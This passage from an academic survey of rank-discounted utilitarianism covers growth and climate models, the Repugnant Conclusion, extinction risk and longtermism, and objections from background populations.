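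The best path never falls. In the model, goods can be stored without loss, so the generations could rearrange any falling path into a rising one, which is equally good under Strong Anonymity. The stored goods would also earn a return, which makes a path better than the falling one possible.

Asheim (2016), in *Sustainable growth*, studies an economy with a constant return on capital, where rank and time discounting agree as long as the return exceeds δ. His formula for the growth rate implies that at a 4 per cent return, Nordhaus's parameters require saving about 30 per cent of net output and Stern's about 97 per cent. The rank rule can therefore combine equal treatment of dates with moderate saving, but only if δ or η is high enough. With Stern's parameters, it would still face Rawls's objection that the poor first generations must save too much.

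Asheim then calibrates several rules to recommend the same growth rate in one such economy and compares them in others. If the return drops below δ, time discounting leads to permanent decline, while rank discounting keeps consumption constant. The undiscounted sum does well there, but in the Ramsey model it may have no best path. When output is proportional to k^α, a best path exists only if η is greater than 1/α, which is 3 when α is one third.

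The second model, named after Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal and Robert Solow, adds an exhaustible resource such as oil. Production needs both capital and the resource, whose stock can only shrink. As the stock dwindles, the return on capital falls towards zero and eventually drops below even a very small δ. Time discounting then drives consumption towards zero. Asheim and Mitra (2008) emphasise in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth* that this happens for any β below 1, even where a constant, positive level of consumption is possible for ever. In the same model, maximising the undiscounted sum leads to unlimited growth and inequality, while leximin, which puts the worst off first, can keep a poor society poor.

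Under rank discounting, consumption rises for a while if the economy is productive enough, then stays level forever. Growth ends when giving up one unit of consumption now can no longer raise every later generation's consumption by more than (1 − β)/β units. The result assumes a constant population and a technology that can sustain some positive level of consumption. The second assumption is substantial when the resource is essential.

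Asheim and Mitra had already derived these paths from a rule they call sustainable discounted utilitarianism. The rule scores a stream recursively, using the present generation's utility and the score of the rest of the stream. If the present generation is no better off than the future, as measured by that score, its utility gets a weight of 1 − β and the future's score gets a weight of β. If the present generation is better off, its utility gets no weight.

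The two rules agree on rising streams but can differ elsewhere. With β = 0.9 and u(x) = x, rank discounting scores both (1, 3, 5, 5, …) and (3, 1, 5, 5, …) at 4.42, whereas sustainable discounting scores them at 4.42 and 4.44 respectively. Sustainable discounting, the older rule, does not treat dates alike, but its plans stay consistent over time. The 2012 paper therefore mainly adds a justification, by showing that someone who insists on treating all dates equally can arrive at the same growth policy.

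### Climate models

In climate models where consumption rises steadily, rank discounting leads to the same policy as time discounting. A stream's rank-discounted score never exceeds its time-discounted score, because sorting puts the largest weights on the lowest levels, and the two scores are equal if the stream never falls. So if the best path under time discounting never falls, it is also best under rank discounting. In *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017) found that the best policy in Nordhaus's DICE model with his standard parameters lets warming reach about 3.5°C, roughly 1°C more than without discounting. Leaving aside changes in population, the warmer path would also be best under rank discounting.

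The results change once the model allows for disasters. Dietz and Asheim (2012), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, ran DICE a thousand times with eight uncertain parameters. They allowed a 3 per cent chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by at least 6.3°C, and they made damages rise more steeply at high temperatures. In a small share of runs, consumption per head fell at some point. Setting δ at 2 per cent and η at 2, they compared business as usual with two schedules of emission cuts. The gains below are changes in the constant level of consumption that would be as good as the whole consumption stream.

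| Limit on carbon dioxide | Time discounting | Sustainable discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the pre-industrial level | +0.2% | +4.7% |
| One and a half times the pre-industrial level | −0.67% | +3.83% |

Under sustainable discounting, the stricter policy turns from a loss into a gain. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few runs with terrible outcomes. For the looser policy, 95 per cent of runs show a gain of 0.72 per cent or less, far below the average of 4.7 per cent. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how likely the modeller thinks extreme damage is. Both policies remain worthwhile under sustainable discounting even at a δ of up to 5 per cent. At a δ of 2 per cent, the best policy under sustainable discounting cuts emissions more than the best policy under time discounting, but yearly emissions still rise for at least a century.

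Dietz and Asheim did not apply the rank rule, but much of their result should carry over to it. When consumption rises, peaks and then falls to a level where it stays, their rule and the rank rule give the same score. Both ignore the generations above the final level and discount the poorer early ones in order. The scores differ when consumption dips and later recovers. Dietz and Asheim also weight each generation by its population, which the 2012 rank rule doesn't do.

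The order of averaging also matters. Dietz and Asheim score each possible future and then average the scores. If they had averaged consumption across futures first, growth in the good runs would have hidden most of the disasters. In *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015) develop a general class of rules that also evaluate each future before averaging. For each possible future, these rules find the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then take the expected value of these levels. Fleurbaey and Zuber use them to question whether discounted utilitarianism and the Ramsey rule deserve their dominance in the debate on discount rates.

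A global average can also hide people who lose while the world as a whole gets richer. Dietz and Asheim mention farmers on marginal land in Africa and low-lying coastal communities in South and Southeast Asia, and propose applying either their rule or rank discounting to models that separate such groups. Related work has used more detailed models with other rules. Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues (2017) calculated carbon prices in a model with rich and poor people within each region, varying time preference and inequality aversion separately. *Priority for the worse off and the social cost of carbon* uses a regional model to compare discounted utilitarianism with a rule that gives extra weight to the badly off but not to earlier dates.

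Ranking people instead of generations could make the discount rate negative even in a growing world. If someone who consumes $40,000 a year today pays to help someone who will live on $5,000 a year in 75 years, the growth term alone gives a rate of −2.8 per cent a year with η at 1. The recipient's lower rank would reduce the rate further.

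## Population size, extinction and the longtermist debate, 2014 to 2026

Policies that change how well people live can also change how many people ever live, and extinction would fix that number for good. Longtermists think the number matters enormously. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are close to the best for the far future, which they define as roughly a century from now onwards. The paper is also a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025).

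The argument rests on how many people could live in the future. If humanity lasts a million years, as a typical mammal species might, with ten billion people in each century, 10^14 people are still to come. That is the lowest figure Greaves and MacAskill use. Their main estimate is 10^24, because even a tiny chance of settling space or creating conscious digital minds greatly raises the expected number. Even on the lowest figure, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point adds a million expected lives.

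The case is less one-sided when costs are included. By their calculations, spending $100 on strengthening health systems against pandemics adds 200 million expected lives on the main estimate but only 0.02 on the lowest, while spending $100 on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives.

These figures all depend on the assumption that the future's value is proportional to the number of people in it. Zuber and Asheim's 2012 rule cannot be used to test that assumption, because it takes who exists as fixed and compares only infinite streams with a generation at every date, which excludes extinction.

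### A rule for populations of different sizes

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, extended rank discounting to finite populations of any size. They rank individual people by their well-being over a whole life, on a scale where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. A population of n people scores

V = Σ β^r (u(x[r]) − u(c)), for r from 1 to n

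where c is a critical level of zero or more. Adding a person at c leaves the score unchanged as long as nobody else is above c.

The sum of the weights has an upper limit, which is 9 when β = 0.9, however many people there are. If c is zero and u(x) = x, ten people at 10 score 58.6, any number of people at 10 score less than 90, and any number at 1 score less than 9.

This is how the rule avoids what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Adding up well-being leads to that conclusion. Subtracting a positive critical level from each life blocks it, but then for any population of people in torment, a large enough population with decent lives below the critical level is worse. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Very Sadistic Conclusion. Both problems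 arise because small amounts, positive or negative, can add up without limit, which rank discounting prevents.

The ceiling can be severe, though. With β = 0.9, a single excellent life at 10 scores 9 and so outranks any number of lives at 1.

Asheim and Zuber also ask how many people should share a fixed stock of goods. Suppose a life is neutral at one unit of consumption, c is zero and utility is minus one divided by consumption (an η of 2). With 28 units to share, the undiscounted sum of utilities favours 14 people with 2 units each, while rank discounting with β = 0.9 favours 10 people with 2.8 each. With 280 units, the undiscounted sum favours 140 people, still with 2 units each. Rank discounting favours only 31 people, with about 9 units each, so the extra resources go mostly into better lives instead of more lives.

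A less welcome consequence is that adding a good life can make things worse. A newcomer at the bottom of the ranking moves everyone else up a rank, which lowers their weights. With ten people at 10 again, a newcomer at 7 raises the score but a newcomer at 6 lowers it. The threshold is about 6.5, and it rises to 9.95 with fifty people at 10. The more well-off people there are, the closer a newcomer must come to their level. The 2022 result that additions never improve an infinite population extends this pattern.

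Asheim and Zuber accept this. They cite Erik Carlson's proof that anyone who holds that adding good lives never makes things worse, and who prefers an equal distribution with a higher average, must accept something like the Repugnant Conclusion.

Some comparisons are harder to accept. Suppose a hundred people live at 1,000, which gives a score of about 9,000. Adding one person at −10, a life of suffering, lowers the score to 8,091. Adding ten people at 1 instead, whose lives are worth living, lowers it to 3,144, because the original hundred move up ten ranks rather than one and are discounted more. Asheim and Zuber limit this problem by capping u. Some lives are then bad enough that adding a certain number of them is always worse than adding any number of good lives.

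### Risk and the chance of extinction

Nobody can choose between certain extinction and certain survival, so the rule also has to deal with probabilities. Asheim and Zuber (2015), in *Evaluating Intergenerational Risks*, do this by ranking possible people. Someone with an even chance of a good or a bad life becomes two possible people, each with a probability of one half. Each takes up as much room in the ranking as their probability, so a person with a one-half chance of existing moves everyone better off up by half a rank. The score becomes

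∫ e^(−δρ) (u(x[ρ]) − u(c)) dρ, for ρ from 0 to ν

where ρ is the position in this ranking and ν is the expected number of people. As δ falls to zero, the formula approaches a sum in which each generation counts by its probability of existing, which is the discounting for extinction that Stern used.

If everyone has the same well-being, only the expected number of people matters. Having five billion people for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between ten billion and none. Many people would want to avoid the coin toss, and Asheim and Zuber note that other rules allow for this aversion to catastrophe.

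Asheim and Zuber also draw what they call a "stark conclusion", that a higher risk of extinction can be an improvement if well-being is falling over time. For example, suppose twenty people live now at a well-being of 10, and twenty more may follow at 5. With β = 0.9, c = 0 and u(x) = x, the score on the 2014 rule's scale is 79 if the second group never exists, 57 if it has an even chance of existing, and 49 if it certainly exists. The later lives are worth living, yet the rule counts their absence as a gain. Asheim and Zuber suggest that the rule would favour more births if people's own well-being depended partly on having descendants, but this redescribes the case without changing the verdict on it.

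### Two longtermist aims

Greaves and MacAskill discuss two ways to help the far future. One is to prevent extinction. The other is to improve the futures in which people survive, for instance by preventing a superintelligent AI, or a dictator who controls one, from permanently locking in a bad society. Total utilitarianism can support both, but rank discounting treats them differently.

Suppose β is so close to 1 that the weight halves only once every ten billion people, about one world population. The weights then sum to about 14.4 billion times the weight of the worst-off person. If the ten billion people alive now are worse off than everyone who comes later, their weights make up half of this total. Later people share the other half, equivalent to 7.2 billion lives at full weight, whether there are 10^14 of them or 10^24.

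A small cut in extinction risk is therefore worth less. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure, a cut of a millionth of a percentage point was worth a million lives. Asheim and Zuber mention, but don't develop, the option of scoring each possible future with the 2014 rule and then averaging the scores. On that approach, the same cut is worth at most 72 full-weight lives. Under their 2015 extension, it is worth practically nothing. If there is an even chance that 10^14 equally well-off people will follow us, the expected number of them is already 5 × 10^13, and the cut adds expected people only at ranks where the weight has halved about 5,000 times.

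Rank discounting weakens the case for the first aim, but it strengthens the case for the second if later people would be worse off than people today. Those later people would fill the lowest ranks, and 10^14 of them would leave the present generation with almost no weight. The rule would then justify a large sacrifice now to raise their well-being, for the same reason that discount rates turn negative when consumption falls. In the example with two groups of twenty, raising the second group from 5 to 10 lifts the score from 49 to 89, compared with 79 for extinction. The rule therefore favours improving a poor future where this is possible, but may favour extinction where it is not.

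Greaves and MacAskill say that their case for longtermism is robust to giving priority to the worse off, but this depends on the kind of priority. Prioritarians give a gain less weight the higher the recipient's own level of well-being, whatever other people have. If that made each future life count for a hundredth as much, 10^24 lives would still count as 10^22, which is enough for the argument from scale. Weights that shrink geometrically with rank have a finite total, so large numbers can't make up for the discount in this way. Someone who accepts these weights could still be a longtermist, but mainly out of concern for futures worse than the present.

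### What a large background population does

So far, the examples have left out the background population, those whose number and well-being are the same whichever option we choose. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show how much depends on it. They call a theory additive if the amount each life contributes to the total doesn't depend on who else exists. Total utilitarianism is additive, while average utilitarianism and rank discounting are not. Tarsney and Thomas think the background population is huge. By their cautious estimate, at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part humans could ever reach.

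They prove that many non-additive theories behave like additive ones when the background population is large enough. In a very large population with average well-being a, adding a person with well-being w changes the average roughly in proportion to w − a. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks options almost exactly as a critical-level theory would, with a as the critical level. Similarly, theories that subtract a penalty for inequality come to resemble prioritarianism.

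Tarsney and Thomas then calculate what average utilitarianism implies about extinction. They assume ten billion people today at well-being level 1, a possible future population of 10^17 at level 2, any background population at level 0 and an even chance of catastrophe. With no background population, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth a loss of only 0.000000002 in the average well-being of people today. With a background population of 10^20, it is worth a loss of 0.02, or 2 per cent of their well-being, which almost exactly matches the additive theory. Average utilitarianism, which seemed indifferent to the size of the future population, therefore gives it great weight when the background population is large.

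Geometric rank discounting instead approaches critical-level leximin as the background population grows. This rule compares populations of equal size by their worst-off members, then by their second worst off if those are tied, and so on. It treats adding a person at the critical level as neutral, and the critical level here is the highest level of well-being in the background. Geometric rank discounting approaches this rule because, if m background people rank between two others, the better off of the two has at most β^m times the weight of the worse off, and that ratio shrinks towards zero as m grows.

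Their example has N background people at 100. One option adds two people at 99. The other adds one at 98 and one at 1,000. With nobody in the background, β = 0.9 and u(x) = x, the second option wins by 898 to 169. With a background, the first option leads by

β − β² − 900β^(N+2)

The first term is the gain from having 99 instead of 98 at the lowest rank. The second term is the loss at the next rank, where the first option has 99 and the second option has a background person at 100. The last term is the loss at the top rank, where the first option has 100 and the second option has 1,000. This loss shrinks as N grows, and once N reaches 86, the first option, with two people at 99, is better.

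Tarsney and Thomas also derive what they call the Snobbish Conclusion. In a population of a hundred people at 100, adding one person at 99 lowers the score by about 0.90. Then adding people at 1,000 raises it by less than 0.22, however many there are. So adding one excellent life, slightly worse than the existing ones, lowers the score by more than any number of even better lives can raise it. "This seems crazy to us," they write, and it is hard to disagree. A β closer to 1 does not remove the problem. If the weight halves every ten billion people, the loss from adding one person at 99 still outweighs the gain from adding any number at 1,000 once the background population reaches about 440 billion people at 100.

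In the limit, if many background lives are at or near the top level, adding future people below that level makes the world worse, however good their lives are. The argument from scale would then count in favour of extinction.

The objection is strong as a test of the principle, but it is less clear how far it applies to what the rule would recommend in the actual world. Background lives that rank below everyone affected by a choice reduce all the relevant weights by the same factor, so they cannot change which option is better. Tarsney and Thomas's estimate of the background population consists mostly of small animals, whose average well-being they suspect is close to zero. The background pushes the rule towards leximin only if it contains many lives at human levels of well-being or above. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, and nobody knows whether advanced civilisations exist elsewhere.

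Rank weights can fall towards a positive floor instead of zero. Tarsney and Thomas show that the rule then approaches total utilitarianism as the background population grows, provided that nobody affected is worse off than the worst-off background person. Each affected person counts at roughly the floor weight. Even if the floor were a thousandth of full weight, 10^14 future lives would count as 10^11, enough to restore the argument from scale.

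But a floor also brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. If every weight in the earlier example rises by 0.001, about 50,000 people at 1 outrank the ten people at 10. In *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, Asheim and Zuber (2018) prove more generally that, within a broad class of rank-based rules, avoiding both the Repugnant and the Very Sadistic Conclusion requires weights with a finite sum. A finite sum also limits the value of a large future, so a defender of these rules can't both avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and keep the full argument from scale.

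### Should unaffected people matter?

A defender might ignore the background population and count only people whom a choice can still affect. Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens would then not count, as most people would expect. Tarsney and Thomas first reply that this gives up the aim of making the world better, since a choice could improve the part we can affect while making the whole worse.

They also show that people who share the same theory can then work against each other. Two average utilitarians, Anna and Ben, choose one after the other, and each counts only people who live after their own choice. Anna can create one person at welfare level 0, who will be gone by the time Ben chooses, or one at −1, who will live later. Ben can then create three people at 5 or one at 6. If Anna picks the person at 0, Ben picks the one at 6, and Anna's average is 3. If she picks the person at −1,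 that life also counts in Ben's average, so he picks the three at 5, and her average is 3.5. She therefore creates the worse life, although both would have a higher average if she created the person at 0 and Ben still created the three at 5.

Their third answer is that much of the background lies in the future anyway. Most choices hardly change how many wild animals will live at each level of well-being over the next century, and that group alone includes at least 10^12 mammals. This answer works better against average utilitarianism than against rank discounting, because under rank discounting, animals that rank below everyone affected don't alter the comparison.

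In their 2018 paper, Asheim and Zuber prefer to count only people who are alive now or will live later. But they accept that unaffected people in this group must matter, and that the dead must count too if plans are to stay consistent over time. They defend this as a drawback worth accepting to escape a dilemma that Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden described in 2010. Some rules let tiny gains for enough well-off people outweigh a large loss to the worst off, while others let a small gain for the worst off justify sacrifices by any number of people. Asheim and Zuber prove that, under their other axioms, every rule whose ranking of outcomes stays the same when each person is duplicated has one of these faults. Rank discounting avoids both in their basic forms because its ranking depends on the absolute number of people, including those who are unaffected.

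They concede that the escape is incomplete. If enough people rank in between, a slight gain for one badly off person can still outweigh a very large loss for many who are better off. The same mechanism produces Tarsney and Thomas's leximin result.
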